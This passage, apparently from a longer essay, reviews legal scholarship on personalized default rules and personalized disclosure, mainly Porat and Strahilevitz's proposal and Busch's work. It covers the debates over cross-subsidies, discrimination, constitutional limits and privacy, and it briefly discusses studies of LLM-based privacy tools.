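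Porat and Strahilevitz are probably right about consumers faking profiles and about cross-subsidies. But they don't consider abuse by merchants when they discuss disclosure, although they treat it as a separate objection to personalized defaults. Lawmakers often require disclosure because they believe sellers are hiding something. A seller who controls the profile could use it to leave out a warning that might lose a sale, and the buyer wouldn't know to ask for it.

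Uncertainty is also a problem whenever a duty to warn depends on a profile. In *Disclosures, Defaults, and Mandatory Rules*, Zamir argues that there are no clear boundaries between disclosure duties, default rules and mandatory rules. The drug example supports this view, since Porat and Strahilevitz call the doctor's silence a "default rule of nondisclosure", and that rule determines whether an injured patient has a claim.

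### Consumer and privacy law

Christoph Busch's *Implementing Personalized Law* (2019) worked out how the idea could operate in European consumer and privacy law. Some of his examples need very little data. An online shop could replace a list of technical requirements with a statement that the software works on the customer's current computer. A credit-card company selling travel insurance could highlight the policy's exclusion of Iraq and Libya to a customer who often goes there.

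Busch is more cautious about sensitive predictions. The American retailer Target used purchases to identify pregnant customers and send them coupons. The law could require a retailer that predicts a pregnancy to warn the customer when she orders alcohol or raw-milk cheese. Busch concedes that this may seem creepy and says only that lawmakers now have the option.

German law already personalizes disclosure in a simple way. Banks must offer advice to customers who have used more than 75% of their overdraft limit for at least six months. Busch suggests a lower threshold, such as 60% or three months, for extraverts on low incomes, because research has found that they spend more on status goods than introverts with similar incomes. This refinement seems less useful than the original rule, because the bank can see the overdraft directly but would have to infer the customer's personality, and such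 inferences are often wrong. The bank could instead lower the threshold for everyone.

Privacy notices are a stronger case for personalization because people's preferences differ and simpler notices have had little effect. Busch cites a study in which a person's answers to three questions about data collection predicted their other answers with 88% accuracy. He thinks even personalized notices will demand too many decisions as more everyday objects collect data, so he proposes a digital assistant that accepts or refuses requests according to the user's preferences and only occasionally asks for explicit consent. An earlier attempt, a 2002 web standard called P3P, let browsers compare websites' privacy policies with users' preferences, but it largely failed because too few companies took part.

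Busch proposes that firms ask some users whether a disclosure helped and run randomized trials to improve it. Consumers would have to opt in, and only firms that already profile their customers would have to personalize disclosures. Regulators would need to audit the algorithms and the data, because they could no longer use a standard checklist to judge whether a firm had complied.

### Filtering by the consumer's own software

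In *AI Agents as Enablers of Personalized Law* (2026), Busch moves the filtering from the seller to the consumer. AI agents, which can search, compare products and make purchases for their users, could read a long disclosure and pick out what matters to a particular person. Sellers would then have to provide more information in machine-readable form. European Union law has started to require this. For example, digital product passports, which contain details about materials and repairs, will become mandatory for various products between 2026 and 2030.

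This approach would make it harder for sellers to use a consumer's profile to withhold warnings, since they would have to give everyone the full information. But consumers would depend on the quality of their agents, and Busch acknowledges that many consumers could not judge it.

### Recent tests

Few published studies from 2025 and 2026 test personalized warnings or contract summaries, and those available offer little evidence on whether personalization prevents harm. ABPI's *Building an online platform to test personalised patient information leaflets* (2025) describes a project in which Pfizer and Britain's National Health Service aim to show that tailoring electronic leaflets to patients' medical histories is feasible.

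A larger European project, Gravitate-Health, brought together 45 partners from 16 countries, according to the Norwegian Centre for E-health Research. Its software highlights the parts of a medicine leaflet that are relevant to the patient. It does not hide or filter the approved text, according to Universidad Politécnica de Madrid's *Gravitate Health* page. A patient whose profile is wrong can therefore still find every warning, but the leaflet is no shorter.

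*You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* (2025) tested a browser extension that uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to assess websites' privacy policies for individual users. In a qualitative study, 22 participants felt better informed but worried that the model might make things up. The study measured how well people thought they understood the policies and was too small to show whether they made better choices. *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (2025) points out that more personalized assessments would require users to reveal more about themselves.

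*Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) offers better numerical evidence, though on a related task. The researchers had language models allow or deny access requests, then compared general decisions with ones personalized to each user's privacy preferences. Among 307 users, personalization raised agreement with the user's own decisions by an average of 4.0 percentage points for one model and 2.6 for another. The effect ranged from a gain of 55 points for one user to a loss of 33 for another.

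The researchers also asked users about 611 cases in which a model had disagreed with them. Users sided with the model in 49% of these cases, with a rate of 60% where they had first allowed access and 27% where they had first denied it. People's first answers therefore don't reliably show what they want on reflection, which is a good reason to ask guinea pigs for their ratings more than once.

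## Fairness, discrimination, privacy and the wider debate

Better predictions would not determine who should pay for the terms people want. Porat and Strahilevitz illustrate this problem with two shoppers, Dana and Jim, who each buy a television and regret it a day later. Dana researches every purchase and has never returned anything that worked. Jim buys on impulse and has often sent things back. New York's default rule lets both return goods for cash within 30 days unless the store displays a different policy.

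### Who pays for the right to return

Porat and Strahilevitz conclude that the efficient default is probably to give Dana the right to return purchases and withhold it from Jim, even though Jim seems to need it more. This is because returns cost the store money, and if everyone pays the same price, Dana pays for some of Jim's returns.

They give no figures, but invented ones can illustrate the argument. Suppose each return costs the store 100. Dana returns 5% of her purchases and values the right to return them at 10, while Jim returns 40% and values it at 30. The right then costs the store an average of 5 per sale to Dana and 40 per sale to Jim. The table assumes that there are equal numbers of each type of shopper and that the store passes on the exact cost of returns.

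| Rule | Added to Dana's price | Added to Jim's price | Dana's net gain | Jim's net gain | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No right for either | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right for both, shared price | 22.5 | 22.5 | −12.5 | 7.5 | −5 |
| Right for Dana only, shared price | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | −2.5 | 5 |
| Right for Dana only, separate prices | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Giving both Jim and Dana the right to return is wasteful because Jim's right costs 40 but is worth only 30 to him. It also makes Dana pay 17.5 more than her own returns cost. If only Dana has the right, a shared price makes Jim pay 2.5 toward it, a much smaller cross-subsidy. Separate prices remove the cross-subsidy.

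The store could try selling the right to return goods as an optional extra, but this would fail if it couldn't tell Jim and Dana apart. At a price of 22.5, only Jim would buy it, and his returns would cost the store 40. At 40, nobody would buy it. Dana would pay 5, but Jim would take that offer too. Data about the shoppers solves this problem by letting the store tell them apart.

But the result depends on how much Jim values the right. If he valued it at 50, both shoppers should have it, and the personalized default would be the same as the uniform one. Dana would still subsidize Jim unless the store charged them different prices. Porat and Strahilevitz's claim that personalized defaults reduce cross-subsidies even at a shared price therefore assumes that frequent users value the right at less than it costs.

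### In defense of cross-subsidies

In 2020 the Tel Aviv University Law Review published a shortened Hebrew version of the article with four critical responses and a reply by Porat. One critic, the law professor Hila Shamir, defended cross-subsidies as a way to protect weaker groups.

Shamir (2020), in *Accommodation Mandates 2.0?*, compares personalized defaults to laws that make employers accommodate workers with disabilities or family responsibilities. Some economists object that employers pass the cost on to those workers by hiring fewer of them or paying them less. Defenders answer that antidiscrimination rules prevent this, so the cost is spread across the whole workforce. Shamir argues that no antidiscrimination law covers the finely divided groups that personalization would create, so sellers could make the people who need a protection pay its full cost.

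Shamir also suggests that poorer shoppers may return more goods because they realize after buying something that they can't afford it. In that case, the 2.5 that Jim pays in the table would come from a poorer shopper and benefit a richer one. She acknowledges that this needs testing, since poorer shoppers might instead have too little time to return things.

In *Responses to the Critiques*, Porat (2020) replies that most default rules don't exist to protect weak groups. Where they do, he thinks the law should protect only the people who need it. If prices stayed the same for everyone, people without the protection would still share its cost, and more of the benefit would go to poorer people. A uniform right can also make poor, careful shoppers subsidize rich, careless ones.

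This is a good argument for targeting help, but it changes the purpose of personalization. In the television example, Dana gets the right because she rarely uses it. A rule that gave rights to people in need would sometimes have to give them to people who use them often, and it would require data about their finances.

Shamir also objects that giving consumers different terms would make it harder for them to act together. She cites the sociologists Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme, who found that countries with universal welfare benefits reduce inequality more than countries that target benefits at the poor. One explanation is that the middle class supports a system it also gains from. Shamir thinks uniform contract terms create a similar common interest. Uniform terms also help people learn their rights, because a shopper who hears that a friend returned a faulty product can expect the same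 treatment.

Porat answers that contracts can differ from person to person without dividing people, just as shoe sizes do. He adds that solidarity usually forms around values, and most default rules have little to do with values. But shoppers can see that shoe sizes differ, while terms based on a profile are mostly hidden, so his reply doesn't answer Shamir's point about learning from friends. Her comparison with the welfare state is weaker, because support for taxes and benefits may have little to do with whether people have the same return policy.

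### Personalized prices

Separate prices remove the cross-subsidy in the television example, but they can also let the seller practice what economists call price discrimination. A store that charges Dana 5 for the right to return covers its costs. If the store knows that she values the right at 10, it could charge her almost 10 and keep nearly all the gain.

Porat and Strahilevitz take seriously the possibility that a seller who knows a customer is afraid of risk could overcharge for reducing it. Price discrimination is also harder to notice when everyone has different terms, because there is no standard deal to compare them with. Porat and Strahilevitz reply that firms already collect this information, so personalized defaults would add little to the problem. Price discrimination can also lower prices for people who otherwise couldn't afford a product.

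Tsachi Keren-Paz, another of the Tel Aviv critics, warned in *His Life Story or a Debtor's Story?* (2020) that personalization could direct some groups toward worse terms and leave them with less control over their lives. According to Porat, Keren-Paz also argued that better information would let sellers take more of the buyers' gains, especially in Israel, where he considered competition too weak to prevent it. Porat answers that sellers who compete on price cannot take everything, because a rival will offer a better deal. Competition protects buyers only if they can compare offers, though, and personalized terms make that harder.

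Lawmakers have begun to require disclosure of personalized prices. Since 2022, European Union law has required traders to tell online shoppers when an automated system has personalized a price. In 2025, New York adopted its own disclosure law for prices that algorithms set using personal data. Shoppers who see these notices learn that the price is personalized, but not whether other people pay less.

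### Surnames and stereotypes

A default can also be unfair when it costs nobody much money. By default, Americans keep their surnames when they marry. Porat and Strahilevitz cite the legal scholar Elizabeth Emens, who reported that only about 10% of married women in one study of the general population had kept theirs. Hardly any men change their names. A default that changed only wives' surnames would therefore suit about 90% of women, compared with about 10% under the current default.

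Porat and Strahilevitz still reject a rule based only on sex, because some women would keep the new name out of inertia and the state would appear to endorse a custom with a sexist history. They also worry that this history has shaped the preferences. These are strong reasons, but they show that matching what most people want is sometimes the wrong goal.

Porat and Strahilevitz are more open to a granular rule. Emens found that 20% of women kept their surnames in one study of Harvard graduates, as did 29% in a sample of New York Times wedding announcements. Education strongly predicted white women's choices but had no effect on those of African American women. Porat and Strahilevitz imagine data showing that 98% of white women with certain shopping habits and little college education take their husbands' names, while only 7% of Asian American women with certain degrees and hobbies do so.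 They also imagine that 88% of vegan men with philosophy doctorates and hybrid cars take their wives' names. They suggest that when predictions are this accurate, the law might reasonably give each group a different default.

In *Discrimination and Distinction in the Age of Personalization* (2020), Tal Zarsky, a law professor at the University of Haifa, doubts that adding more variables solves the problem. He accepts that the direct harm from a default is often small because people can opt out. He worries about the message it sends about a group, which can strengthen existing prejudices, and statistics may make those prejudices look scientific. People could draw the same conclusion from a formula with ten variables if one of them is sex, or if the results differ between men and women. Zarsky admits that this harm is speculative and hard to measure.

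He would ban sensitive variables such as race, sex and religion, with narrow exceptions. A government body would test each model on simulated data before anyone used it, then check the results regularly. Porat agrees that there should be a supervising body but would not rule out sensitive variables. He thinks that if ethnicity is the best way to identify people at risk of a disease, preventing illness is worth some risk of stereotyping, and that officials can explain why they are warning that group.

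Porat's medical example is convincing because the benefit is large, but it is much smaller in inheritance, his and Strahilevitz's leading example. Listokin and Morley's survey found only a small difference between similar men and women, so a model that ignored sex would lose little accuracy. The supervising body would still need some sensitive data, because it couldn't check whether a model treats racial groups differently without knowing the race of the people in its test.

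### What the Constitution allows

Porat and Strahilevitz thought the Supreme Court might allow even a surname default based only on sex, though they called the constitutional question close. They relied mainly on *Nguyen v. INS* (2001), which concerned children born abroad to unmarried parents. The law presumed that an American mother's child was a citizen, but required an American father to acknowledge or prove his paternity. The Court upheld the difference, partly because a mother's relationship to her child is clear at birth. Porat and Strahilevitz saw the law as a kind of default rule that put a burden on fathers similar to that of opting out of a name change.

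The constitutional question is less close now. In *Sessions v. Morales-Santana* (2017), the Court struck down another part of the same citizenship law, which required unmarried fathers to have lived in the United States much longer than unmarried mothers before they could pass on their citizenship. The Court rejected the old assumptions about the roles of mothers and fathers behind that rule. It left *Nguyen* in place because that case concerned proof of parenthood and steps that fathers could easily take. A surname default rests on a generalization about how wives behave and has nothing to do with proving parenthood, so it looks more like the rule the Court struck down.

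Porat and Strahilevitz also cited *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), which allowed a law school to consider race as one of many factors in admissions, and suggested that courts might likewise be more comfortable with race or sex as one part of a granular formula. In *SFFA v. Harvard* (2023), the Court ruled against admissions programs at Harvard and the University of North Carolina that considered race alongside many other factors. Combining race with other variables is therefore no longer a reliable defense, and a state would find it very hard to justify a surname default that treated white and Asian American women differently. The ruling did not concern sex classifications, which courts review under a less demanding test.

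### Defaults too important to personalize

Porat and Strahilevitz make an exception for what they call "fundamental values" default rules, which only an explicit waiver can remove, whatever preferences are predicted from the data. The warranty of habitability in the falling plaster example could be one of these rules. Treating it as one would be a compromise between a personalized warranty and a mandatory one.

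One reason for the exception is that the two possible mistakes are unequal. Let p be the probability that a tenant would want the warranty, H the harm of wrongly withholding it and L the loss from wrongly imposing it. Withholding the warranty is the better choice only if

pH < (1 − p)L, or equivalently p < L/(H + L).

For example, if H is 19 times L, the data would have to show a less than 5% chance that the tenant wants the warranty. The personality predictions that Porat and Strahilevitz cite are far less accurate than that.

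Shamir adds that working out preferences from data always involves interpretation. A tenant who has always rented cheap apartments may care about an apartment's condition but be unable to afford a better one. Porat and Strahilevitz would compare tenants with similar incomes, which helps, but tenants with the same income may still have different debts or numbers of children.

An explicit waiver can be weak protection too, because a landlord could put one in every lease. Shamir similarly argues that, for some rights, only a mandatory rule can withstand pressure from the stronger party. She gives the example of parental leave. In the United States, where mothers do not have to take leave, 23% return to work within two weeks of giving birth, and surveys suggest that many would have liked to stay home longer.

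Keren-Paz objected that the exception makes the proposal much narrower. Porat disagrees because he thinks the great majority of contract defaults involve no such values. But lawmakers would still have to decide which defaults involve them, and Porat and Strahilevitz expect lawmakers to disagree.

### Privacy

Personalized defaults need personal data, so stricter privacy laws make them less accurate or impossible. Porat and Strahilevitz present this as a trade-off. If firms cannot track people, the law has to use cruder categories such as age and sex, or return to uniform rules. They expected many consumers to accept more tracking once they saw the benefits.

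They also suggested using personal data to protect privacy. Do Not Track was a browser setting that asked websites not to record a user's activity. Advertisers wanted it off by default, and many said they would ignore it in Microsoft's browser, which turned it on automatically. Porat and Strahilevitz proposed turning it on for people whose profiles showed that they cared about privacy and leaving it off for the rest. But everyone would first have to be profiled to find out who objects to profiling. Asking people to choose a setting when they first open the browser would avoid this.

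Birnhack (2020), in *Personalized Privacy*, argues that anyone who relies on big data must take privacy seriously. According to Porat, Birnhack would require people's consent before anyone collects their data, whether the data is used to set their own defaults or other people's. People would then control how others use information about them, even when the use seems harmless or helpful.

Porat thinks this gives privacy too much weight. He compares data collection to a public authority's counting cars at an intersection to improve traffic flow, which few drivers would mind. He also argues that personalization would add little to the data sellers already gather. A seller would see only the default rules for a particular sale, not the profile behind them.

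The comparison with counting cars is weak, because the authority doesn't need to know who is driving, while a personalized default requires a record of one person's behavior over time. Hiding the profile from sellers is a better safeguard, but they can still learn about a buyer from the defaults themselves. In the television example, a store that sees a right to return on Dana's list can infer that she is a careful shopper. A seller who saw many of her defaults could learn much more.

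Birnhack's demand for consent may also be easier to meet than Porat suggests. The guinea pigs would have agreed to take part, and other people's data would mainly be used to match them to the guinea pigs. If only people who asked for personalized defaults were matched, nearly everyone whose data mattered would have consented. Porat still accepts such an opt-in system as a possibility.

Porat's reply also gives the state a larger role. The 2014 article gave firms a leading part too, but in 2020 he wrote that the state should be responsible for personalized defaults, as it is for uniform ones. State responsibility addresses Shamir's fear that large companies would write the rules for their own benefit, and makes it easier to keep profiles away from sellers. However, it would probably give a government agency access to detailed records of people's behavior and personalities. In the United States,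 it would also bring the defaults more directly under the Constitution, which mainly restricts the government.

### From default rules to personalized law

In 2014 Porat and Strahilevitz presented their proposal as part of a larger idea, personalized law. They noted that the law already takes some personal differences into account, such as insanity in criminal cases. They had misgivings about going much further in criminal law, where a prediction could stigmatize people for traits they partly inherited. Even in contract law, they thought that personalized terms nobody could change would raise enough difficulties to need a separate article.

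Porat soon took up some of these extensions with Omri Ben-Shahar. In 2016 they proposed personalizing negligence law, so that the care expected of people would depend on their abilities and the risks they create. In 2019 they turned to mandatory rules in contract law. As Porat describes the idea, consumers who are poorly informed or prone to mistakes would receive protections that others would not.

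Under these proposals, people could no longer opt out of a rule based on a mistaken prediction. If an algorithm wrongly classifies a consumer as well informed, the consumer could lose a protection and have no right to demand it back. People would also have more reason to manipulate their profiles, as Porat and Strahilevitz predicted.

The University of Chicago Law Review held a symposium on personalized law in 2018 and published the papers, including Busch's on disclosure, in 2019. Ben-Shahar and Porat's book *Personalized Law* followed in 2021. By 2026, Busch had turned to studying consumers' own AI agents.

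Some critics question the purpose of personalized law more than its accuracy. The legal scholar Philip Bender argues that default rules should express public values as well as private preferences. This objection applies to one of Porat and Strahilevitz's own examples, the "radical possibility" of treating some workplaces as unionized by default because extraverted and neurotic people are more likely to join unions. They don't recommend it, partly because personality may explain why union campaigns succeed without showing what workers want. But even if lawmakers could predict workers' wishes perfectly, a society would still have to decide how much power it wants unions to have.

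Legal scholar Horst Eidenmüller argues that personalized law suits only welfarist aims, which judge laws by how well off they make people. This objection is stronger against personalized negligence than against most personalized defaults. Someone injured by a careless driver may reasonably ask why the driver's personal traits should affect the right to compensation. A default delivery term, however, exists mainly to give the buyer and seller what they would have chosen, so it makes sense to base it on their preferences. Porat and Strahilevitz reach much the same conclusion, since they recommend personalized defaults chiefly where the law already readily lets people decide for themselves.
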